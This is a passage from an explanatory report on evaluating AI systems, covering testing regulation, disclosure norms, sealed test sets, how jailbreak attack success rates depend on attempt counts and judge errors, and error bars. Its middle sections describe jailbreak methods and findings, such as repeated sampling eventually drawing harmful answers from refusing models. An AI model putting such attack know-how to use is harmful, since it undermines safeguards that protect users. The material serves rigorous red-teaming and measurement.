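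At the federal level, testing before release is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework in August. However, the government had already used export controls in June to force Claude Fable 5 off the market, so companies may not feel free to refuse testing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

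### Medical devices as a comparison

Rules for medical devices are older and in some ways more demanding. In the US, makers of devices that run software and can connect to the internet must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they keep the devices secure. In its guidance, the FDA asks for reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Each report should cover the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants that firm's original report, not the manufacturer's summary. The guidance isn't formally binding, but a company that ignores it risks having its application refused.

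The FDA also lets manufacturers have updates to an AI model authorised in advance. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer needs a new application only for significant changes outside it.

Penetration tests look for security failures, though, and would not reveal that an agent misreads a missing body weight. For clinical safety, US regulators clear most devices with AI on the basis that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no study that follows patients forward in time. The hospital's agent might not count as a device at all, because US law exempts some decision-support software if it is meant to let a doctor independently review the reasons for each recommendation. The vendor could argue that the morning approval step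 allows this review, but the argument is weak on a ward where doctors approve everything.

For the prescription agent, the rules therefore come to this:

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the hospital's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Draft | Only tests on fixed cases that software can score |
| The Network's guide | No | Published in July 2026 | Hardly, since it leaves out agents and red teaming |
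| STREAM | No | Published in 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 | Only the model inside the agent, if it is large enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with Article 55 | In use | Same as Article 55 |
| EU high-risk rules | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force | Only the developer of the underlying model |
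| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only the developer of the underlying model |
| US federal tests before release | Officially no | Framework complete since August 2026 | No, they concern hacking |
| FDA device rules | Yes | In force | Yes, if the agent counts as a device |

### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Bommasani and colleagues scored 13 companies and found an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. The index also covers topics such as energy use and training data, so a company could score well while disclosing little about its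 safety tests.

One indicator is whether developers disclose how much of their test material was also in the training data. No major developer did so adequately. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

Academic papers also leave out a lot. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Four papers on older, fixed benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model or fully specified the harness, the software around the model during a test. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the figures are rough, but the missing items are the ones another team would need to repeat the work.

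In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure is worst where the stakes are highest. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code, its model and a fixed test set. When a company reports that an outside red team found its model gave no serious help with biological weapons, readers may get only a paragraph of prose. The researchers based this comparison on their own ratings, not a count. Anthropic's account of the outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1 is a partial exception to this pattern.

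Anthropic was fairly open when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own assessments. But important parts of Anthropic's risk assessment remained redacted, and nobody outside the company could rerun the tests behind its conclusions.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that would apply to safety claims about the most capable models. A safety claim states that a system is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a measurement that becomes a safety claim when a paper uses it to argue that the company was right to release the model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges how much depends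 on this step from measurement to claim, since by "safer than its predecessor" the company means that a model scored better on tests somebody built.

Authors would attach a claim inventory to their paper, listing each safety claim and the materials a reader would need to check it. For each claim they would also describe the scope of the test: which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, whether the test ran offline or in the live product, and what remains uncertain. How much they could then claim would depend on who had been able to see the evidence:

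| Tier | When it applies | What the authors show | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Whatever the results support |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Everything to a confidential panel, and a summary with reasons for the redactions to the public | Strong claims with stated qualifications |
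| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can review the evidence | Background information only |

Under the restricted tier, authors could still mention a secret test, but they could not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This rule is the most original part of the proposal. Companies can currently either publish evidence or ask for trust, and the rule would put companies that ask for trust at a disadvantage.

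An invented example in the paper shows how controlled review might work. A developer claims, based on 2,400 secret prompts, that its model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. The review panel sees the prompts and finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The developer tested the model without the tools an agent would have, and did not check whether the model could tell it was being tested. The AI judge also disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts. At that rate, people would have reached a different verdict on roughly 190 of the 2,400 prompts, which matters a great deal if the result was close to the threshold. The public would learn these findings without seeing the prompts.

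The proposal has limited reach because companies announce most of their safety claims in system cards and blog posts, which no conference reviews, and release models faster than a conference can assess a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give more weight to reviewed findings. That may hold for research on safety methods, but a company won't delay a model's release for months to wait for a conference decision. The tiers would cover more safety claims if a regulator applied them to system cards. The EU already has something like the controlled tier, since signatories of the Code give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and publish a summary where needed. But it has no rule requiring a company to weaken its public claims when the evidence stays secret.

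### Does disclosure spread dangerous knowledge?

Some test materials would help a criminal. A set of questions and correct answers about making a nerve agent is close to a manual, and a log of successful jailbreaks would show other people how to repeat them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada therefore advises evaluators to sort their findings by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more, and the developer learns which vulnerabilities it has to repair. Evaluators can publish how they wrote and checked a dangerous set of questions, with a few harmless made-up examples.

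This objection justifies less secrecy than companies practise. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many hours the testers worked, which version they attacked, how often the judge was wrong or who paid. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that companies almost never publish why they set a danger threshold where they did. A few of those reasons may be sensitive, but publishing most of them would help readers far more than attackers.

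Confidential review risks conflicts of interest, because few people are qualified to judge these tests and many of them have worked with the companies concerned. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit panel members to three-year terms, exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, and log all access to the materials. These precautions are reasonable, but in a small field they could leave a panel with nobody who knows the subject.

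The proposal is also unclear about which evidence is too dangerous for a panel. Its example for the restricted tier is a live test of AI help with weapons of mass destruction, yet under its appendix, claims about such weapons would go to a government institute equipped to review them. The appendix's approach is better because governments already employ people with security clearance who handle such material, so a company should rarely be able to say that nobody can check its evidence.

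### Sealed test sets

Publishing a test online can also spoil it. Developers train their models on text from the internet, so the test's questions and answers can end up in the training data. The next model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Evaluators sometimes put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can filter them out, but this relies on every developer doing so and on nobody copying the questions without the string.

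A sealed test set avoids this because an outside body keeps the questions secret, tests the model a developer submits, and releases only the score. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models on exclusive data in selected areas. Participation is voluntary, and the programme will grow in four phases. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

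Evaluators can also seal part of a test and publish the rest. Suppose pharmacists write 1,000 cases for prescription agents, publish 200 chosen at random and keep the other 800 secret. If an agent later gets 92% of the published cases right and 78% of the sealed ones, it was probably trained on the published cases, and the 78% is the better guide to its performance. Any hospital can read the 200 published cases and judge whether they resemble its own patients' cases. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends holding back a large share, because a developer can use even a small published sample to generate thousands of similar training questions.

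Sealing a test makes it harder to check. If the pharmacists recorded the wrong dose in 30 of the 800 sealed cases, outsiders can't find the mistakes, and agents lose marks for giving the correct dose in those cases. Only the keeper can reproduce the score. A second body could be allowed to inspect the cases and rerun the test in confidence, as in the controlled tier.

Developers can also see test questions that are meant to stay secret, because most evaluators reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer could read the questions as they arrive. The power in the Commission's draft to have logging switched off addresses this risk. An evaluator without that power has to get the developer to agree by contract to switch logging off, or run the model on its own computers.

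Releasing scores also gives vendors information they can exploit. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of its agent to a test with 600 sealed cases, and each version would get 90% of such cases right in the long run. Their scores will differ by chance, and if the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 92.3% on average. The vendor can then advertise that figure without having improved anything. The keeper of the test can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and publishing the score from each one.

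Sealing works for measurement but helps little with exploration, where each attack builds on the last. A red team can turn its successful attacks into a sealed set for retests, as long as it doesn't give the developer those same attacks to use in repairs.

### Can small teams afford it?

Paperwork is a bigger burden for a university group or start-up, which may have two people and a deadline, than for a large company with staff to do it. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need only minutes to establish that the rule doesn't apply to them, and that a full claim inventory would take several hours. Several hours seems realistic for writing the inventory, but it leaves out the work behind it, such as having people check a judge's verdicts or running a test often enough to estimate its uncertainty.

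Controlled review takes much more time. The proposal allows 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each paper and begins with at most five papers a year. If twenty teams applied, fifteen would have to wait, accept a lighter review by one expert or go to another institution. Well-known companies would probably come first, because the proposal reserves the full panel for claims with the largest expected effect on policy.

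Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the burden of compliance by exempting small developers. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the EU's Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help. These thresholds suit catastrophic risks from very large models better than risks in a hospital, where an agent sold by a ten-person company could propose fatal doses. Patients would be safer if the duty to test depended on what the product does, and if vendors could meet part of that duty by submitting the agent to a sealed test already funded by a public body.

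## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose two vendors each offer the hospital a prescription agent, and each has hired a red team. Vendor A reports an attack success rate of 4% and vendor B reports 12%, but the teams measured success differently. A's testers made one attempt at each attack goal, such as getting the agent to double a dose of blood thinner. B's testers made ten attempts at each goal and counted it as achieved if any of them worked. If all goals are equally hard and attempts are independent, B's agent fails on about 1.3% of attempts, compared with 4% for A's, and A's agent would have scored about 34% under B's rule.

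### What a rate estimates

A group of Microsoft researchers, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out when such a comparison is sound. They start from the fact that an attack success rate only describes what happened in one test. People use it to draw a wider conclusion, such as how easily an attacker could harm patients, and for that purpose it is an estimate of a true quantity that nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. Three things define it:

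- **Success criteria:** which responses count as a failure of the system. These are the criteria that an ideal expert would apply. The judge in the actual test, which may be a person, a program or a model, only approximates them.
- **A distribution of goals:** what attackers want and how often they want it. The requests in the test stand in for this distribution.
- **Conditions:** the attacker's access and resources, the number of attempts and the settings of the system.

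Two rates are comparable if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. The two vendors' figures fail the first requirement, as would a trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The trial would favour the new drug even if it were no better, and enrolling more patients would not remove the bias.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if they come from the same test. If a developer trained its newest model on the test's requests, that model's score no longer measures the same thing as the older model's. Rates from different tests can still be comparable. A hospital in Montreal that attacks an agent with French records can compare its rate with that of a Toronto hospital that uses English records, as long as both define a dangerous proposal in the same way.

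The definition also has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the response contains the word hibiscus" would be a precise but useless criterion for unsafe behaviour. A vendor could make a milder version of this mistake by counting how often its agent breaks a formatting rule, which is easy to score but has little to do with whether patients come to harm.

### How the counting rule changes the rate

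An attack success rate is usually a share of goals, not of attempts, so someone has to decide how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392.

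In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an older one, GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 respectively and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that Generation Exploitation had drawn 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 settings) and put forward the most promising one, while GCG had a single answer per request. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better. GCG may still be the weaker of the two, but finding out would require giving it 392 tries as well.

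The Microsoft group then reran part of the study, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the same model, about 20% of single answers succeeded at almost any temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

Two attacks can have the same average success rate on one attempt but very different rates over 49, because the average does not show how success is spread over the goals. Suppose that 20 of 100 goals succeed every time and 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each goal gets one attempt or 49, counting a goal as a success if any attempt works. If every goal instead has a 20% chance on each attempt, the rate is still about 20% for one attempt but nearly 100% for 49. Raising the temperature moved many requests from practically no chance of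 success to a small one, which has little effect on the rate for one attempt but a large effect over 49.

The 34% calculated for vendor A has the same problem because it assumes that all goals are equally hard. If attacks on A's agent always succeed for 4% of the goals and never for the rest, ten attempts per goal would still give 4%. A's rate under B's rule could be anywhere from 4% to 34%, so the hospital can't tell which agent is harder to attack without results for each goal.

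If repetition alone can raise a rate this much, a new attack should have to do better than repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests from a large comparison of attacks by Chu and colleagues. They sent each request 50 times, unaltered, at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original comparison reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they make it doubtful that many of the attacks improved on repetition.

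Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the strictest judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. So the increase is partly real. A model that refuses a request once may comply on a later try, and a test with one try per request will miss that.

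The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, first allowing the rewriting attack up to 25 answers per goal and DeepInception only one. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When each attack was allowed at most five answers, DeepInception's rate was 66% and rewriting's was 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the second set-up also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. The researchers also ran each version only once.

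Attacks also have settings, so researchers must choose how to count results across them. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran the PAIR attack on a small Mistral model with nine combinations of settings. The best combination succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, while for 88% of requests at least one combination succeeded. They recommend publishing all three figures. A developer deciding what to repair needs the 88%, since an attacker can change the settings too. For someone comparing two attacks, the average shows whether the 69% was typical or a lucky choice of settings.

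The right counting rule depends on the threat model. An employee who alters one patient's record gets one attempt before the next morning's review, so the single-attempt rate applies. Someone who can run a copy of the agent in private can try hundreds of times and use only what works. Even then, a best-of-392 rate may overstate the danger, because the attacker has to recognise which of the 392 answers is correct, and a provider may notice hundreds of nearly identical requests. Where the number of attempts is uncertain, testers can report the success rate after, for example, one, ten and a hundred attempts, so that readers can use the rate that fits their situation.

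### How judge errors distort a rate

Two tests with the same goals and the same number of attempts can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes contribute TPR × a to the measured rate and failed attacks contribute FPR × (1 − a), so

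expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System 2 looks worse by 14 percentage points only because the judge more readily labels its answers as successful attacks. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem.

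False positives inflate the reported attack success rate most when the true rate is low. If attacks on a well-defended agent succeed 1% of the time, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will report about 5.9%, and most of that will be false positives. If the vendor then halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall by less than half a percentage point.

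With known error rates, the equation can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems in the table then come out at 0.50, as they should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. Reusing one system's error rates for another saves labelling work but can distort the comparison. Applying System 1's error rates to System 2 would give an estimate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, for System 2 and widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which sharing error rates made the better of two models appear worse with high confidence. That test used biology exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for any subject.

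Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would, over 50 attempts per goal, count 39.5% of goals as achieved even if every attempt had failed. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a judge that misjudges one answer to a request may well misjudge the next, which would lower the figure. Still, an attack with many attempts has more chances to be wrongly counted as successful than an attack with one.

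The same study contains an extreme case of judge error. One judge, a program that looked for refusal phrases, gave an attack named low-resource languages a success rate of 96.0% across three models. Another judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, gave it 2.7%, and the attack fell from first place among eight to last. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

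Few people would now defend judging an attack's success by searching for refusal phrases, but there is less agreement about how accurate the better judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best one, JADES, matched the human labels on 92% of the answers in one dataset and 95% in the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did only slightly better than chance.

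Most of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and they found just 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful. This selection excluded most plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The result therefore reveals little about accuracy on all answers, but an attack success rate counts only the flagged ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting for false positives moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Similarly, in Mu's results, one of the weaker judges classified 85.5% of the answers in a dataset correctly, yet 35% of the answers it counted as successful attacks were not.

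### Eight judges and the same answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers choose their judges in 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

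To see what difference this makes, Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 requests each, and gave the same 2,080 answers to eight judges that the papers had used. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers that came from one of the attacks, GCG. By those labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes were for Llama 3:

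| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Whether a paper finds Llama 3 to be the more robust model could depend on whether it used the HarmBench classifier, which favours Llama 3, or OpenAI Moderation, which does not. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the human annotator had labelled as successful attacks, and nearly all 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation scores only the answer, not the request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator had not labelled as successful attacks, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

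A judge can also produce the right total while misclassifying some answers. One of the eight judges was a language model with a short instruction to rate harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as a success. It found 48 successes, the same number as the annotator, but 16 of them were false and it missed 16 real ones. The threshold also affected the success rate, which fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work.

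These results are weaker evidence than the two opposite rankings suggest. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and six of them put the two models within one point of each other. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap measured by OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant. The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a trial run. Under that criterion, instructions for a weapon counted even if they would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. Another annotator might have chosen a different criterion. The study covered only English requests and two small models from 2023 and 2024, so its rates are not evidence about current products.

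Every judge agreed on one comparison, in which the second attack, refusal-direction ablation, beat GCG by 58 to 91 points, depending on the judge and the model. The choice of judge could easily produce a gap of three points but is unlikely to produce one that large. Gaps well above three points may still come from the judge, however. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), two widely used judges scored more than five million answers, and their rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

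### Are the harmful requests harmful?

An attack success rate is also misleading if the requests don't represent what attackers want. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against the policy that OpenAI probably had at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so an attack might count as successful if the model said yes and asked for details. Chu and colleagues had concluded that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's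 explicit ban.

In the original results, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests succeeded at the first try without any attack, depending on the model. This was a warning sign, because a rate that high can mean either that the models are unsafe or that many of the requests are harmless. The 83% from repeated asking comes from the same 160 requests, so harmless ones probably raised that figure too.

A test set can also contain near-duplicate requests. AdvBench, which Wan and colleagues used, was the set that the 76 papers reused most often. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), over 45% of its requests are nearly identical to others in the set. A model that has learned to refuse one such request gets credit for refusing all its near-copies. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had selected to remove duplicates, but three of the 50 are still about how to break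 into government databases.

Many researchers test only part of a dataset to save computing time. Beyer and colleagues found that some used as few as 40 requests, often without explaining clearly how they chose them. Two papers can therefore name the same dataset and model but report results for different requests.

Comparing attack success rates between kinds of harm is especially risky. If attacks succeed on 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about hate speech, the model may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content requests may be milder. There is no standard way to make requests in two categories equally difficult.

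In practice, the framework is harder to apply to attacks than to ordinary errors. For ordinary errors, the relevant distribution is the hospital's patients, and the hospital can sample them at random from last year's records. No such record exists for attackers' goals, and the known attacks are probably not typical. The test's designer has to decide which goals matter and how much weight each gets, so the estimand is partly a convention. The hospital can still compare two vendors under the same convention, but neither rate would predict how often real attacks on the hospital will succeed.

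### What a comparable report states

The recommendations in these papers overlap a good deal. Put together, they ask a red team that publishes a success rate to state:

- what counts as a success, with the threshold if the judge gives a score;
- the goals and how the team chose them;
- the version and settings of the system, and what the attacker could see and change;
- the number of attempts per goal, when the team stopped trying, and how several attempts became one result;
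- the success rate when the team simply repeated the unaltered request as many times;
- the judge's version and instructions, and its TPR and FPR for each system and each attack;
- the outcome of every attempt, grouped by goal.

The last item is the most useful because it lets others recount the results under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If vendor B has kept such a log, the hospital can calculate a single-attempt rate, like A's 4%, from the first attempt on each goal without paying for another test. Before comparing the two rates, it would still have to find out whether the two red teams pursued similar goals and judged the answers the same way. If they didn't, the hospital could write one set of goals for both agents and have the same pharmacists score the results without knowing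 which agent produced them.

Estimating the judge's error rates takes the most work. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence, a manageable number. But if attacks succeed 5% of the time, 100 random answers will contain about five successes, far too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate. Checkers need to include extra answers that the judge flagged, or on which two judges disagreed, and correct for this non-random selection when they calculate the error rates.

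Beyer and colleagues also present the case for tolerating imperfect measurements. Researchers in other areas, such as image generation, made rapid progress with measures known to be flawed, and small, cheap tests let more people try out ideas. This is a reasonable defence of rough comparisons in research, where a later study can correct an early mistake. It is less convincing for a hospital that buys one agent over another because its attack success rate is a few percentage points lower, and then uses it for years.

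Red teaming that aims to discover faults doesn't need a success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their argument. The testers who noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice had found something worth fixing, however often it happened. If a red team shows that one altered body weight leads the hospital's agent to propose a fatal dose, the vendor should likewise repair the fault whether the attack works every time or once in fifty. But the hospital can't rank the vendors by the number of such discoveries. If one red team finds nine faults in its agent and another finds four in the other agent, the first team may only have had more time or a more skilled pharmacist.

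## How should the uncertainty of a result be reported?

Suppose the hospital and the vendor have agreed on what counts as a dangerous proposal and who judges it, and the vendor reports that its agent fails on 6% of difficult cases. That figure could come from 3 failures in 50 cases or from 3,000 in 50,000, and the hospital should trust the second result far more. The vendor should at least report the number of failures and the number of cases. Given 30 failures in 500 cases, as in the earlier example, anyone can estimate how far chance alone could have moved the figure.

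### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If the vendor drew another 500 cases of the same kind, the agent would probably fail on a slightly different number. The standard error measures this variation. It is the standard deviation that the failure rate would have over many such draws, and for a rate p in n independent cases it is approximately

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

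If a test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual formula is p ± 1.96 × SE, which here gives 3.9% to 8.1%. The 95% describes the method over many tests, because any single interval either contains the true rate or misses it.

Some charts instead show bars of one standard error, which here would run from 4.9% to 7.1%. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the true rate has about a 1 in 40 chance of lying above the bar, but the true rate lies above such bars about 1 time in 6. The checklist for authors in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) allows bars of one standard error if authors label them. It also includes a question about whether a bar shows a standard error or a standard deviation. The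 distinction matters here because the standard deviation of the 500 individual outcomes is about 24 points.

### Related cases and paired comparisons

Most current advice on error bars for language models starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wanted evaluators to treat a test as an experiment instead of a contest for the highest number. The paper's running example compares two invented models on three real tests:

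| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three tests, but the only statistically significant difference is on MATH, where Galleon scores higher. A difference is significant at the 5% level only if its 95% interval excludes zero, and only the MATH interval does.

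The MGSM result shows why related questions shouldn't be treated as independent. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail on it in French too. The 2,500 answers therefore contain less information than answers to 2,500 separate problems would. Someone who treated them as independent would get an interval of about −5.0 to −0.4 and conclude that Dreadnought was better.

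Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. The sum is close to zero if answers within a group are unrelated, and if they always agree, each group counts as a single question. Miller applied this correction to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

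The hospital could have the same problem if, to save work, it took six nights from each of 100 patients instead of drawing 600 nights at random. If the agent failed on 4% of those nights, the simple formula would give a margin of ±1.6 points. But if the correlation between results from two nights of the same patient is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times as large, and the margin grows to ±2.9 points.

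Pairing works in the other direction and makes intervals narrower. When two systems answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. If r is the correlation between their scores,

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose agents A and B each review the same 600 patient-nights. A fails on 36 and B on 24, a difference of 2 percentage points. From these totals alone, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the hospital can't tell which agent is safer. Suppose the case-by-case results then show that both agents failed on the same 20 nights, A alone on another 16 and B alone on 4. A paired interval, which compares the agents night by night, is +0.5 to +3.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that B is safer.

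There is a real difference between the two agents, even though their separate intervals overlap, at roughly 4.4% to 8.2% and 2.7% to 5.9%. Readers often take such an overlap to mean that there is none. The hospital can do the paired calculation only if both vendors hand over their results for each case, which takes them almost no effort.

### Repeated runs and the size of a test

Because a model's answers vary between runs, part of the variance in a score comes from the model and part from the choice of questions. Miller writes the two parts separately. If each of n questions gets K answers,

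variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Running each question more often shrinks only W/K. Miller's example has questions whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

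Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero as an easier way to remove W, even though the model then gives nearly the same answer every time. In a true/false version of the example, a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. W disappears, but B triples to 1/4, which is what B and W added up to before. The result is therefore no more precise, and the evaluator has tested the model at a setting that users may never choose.

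Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many questions it needs. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

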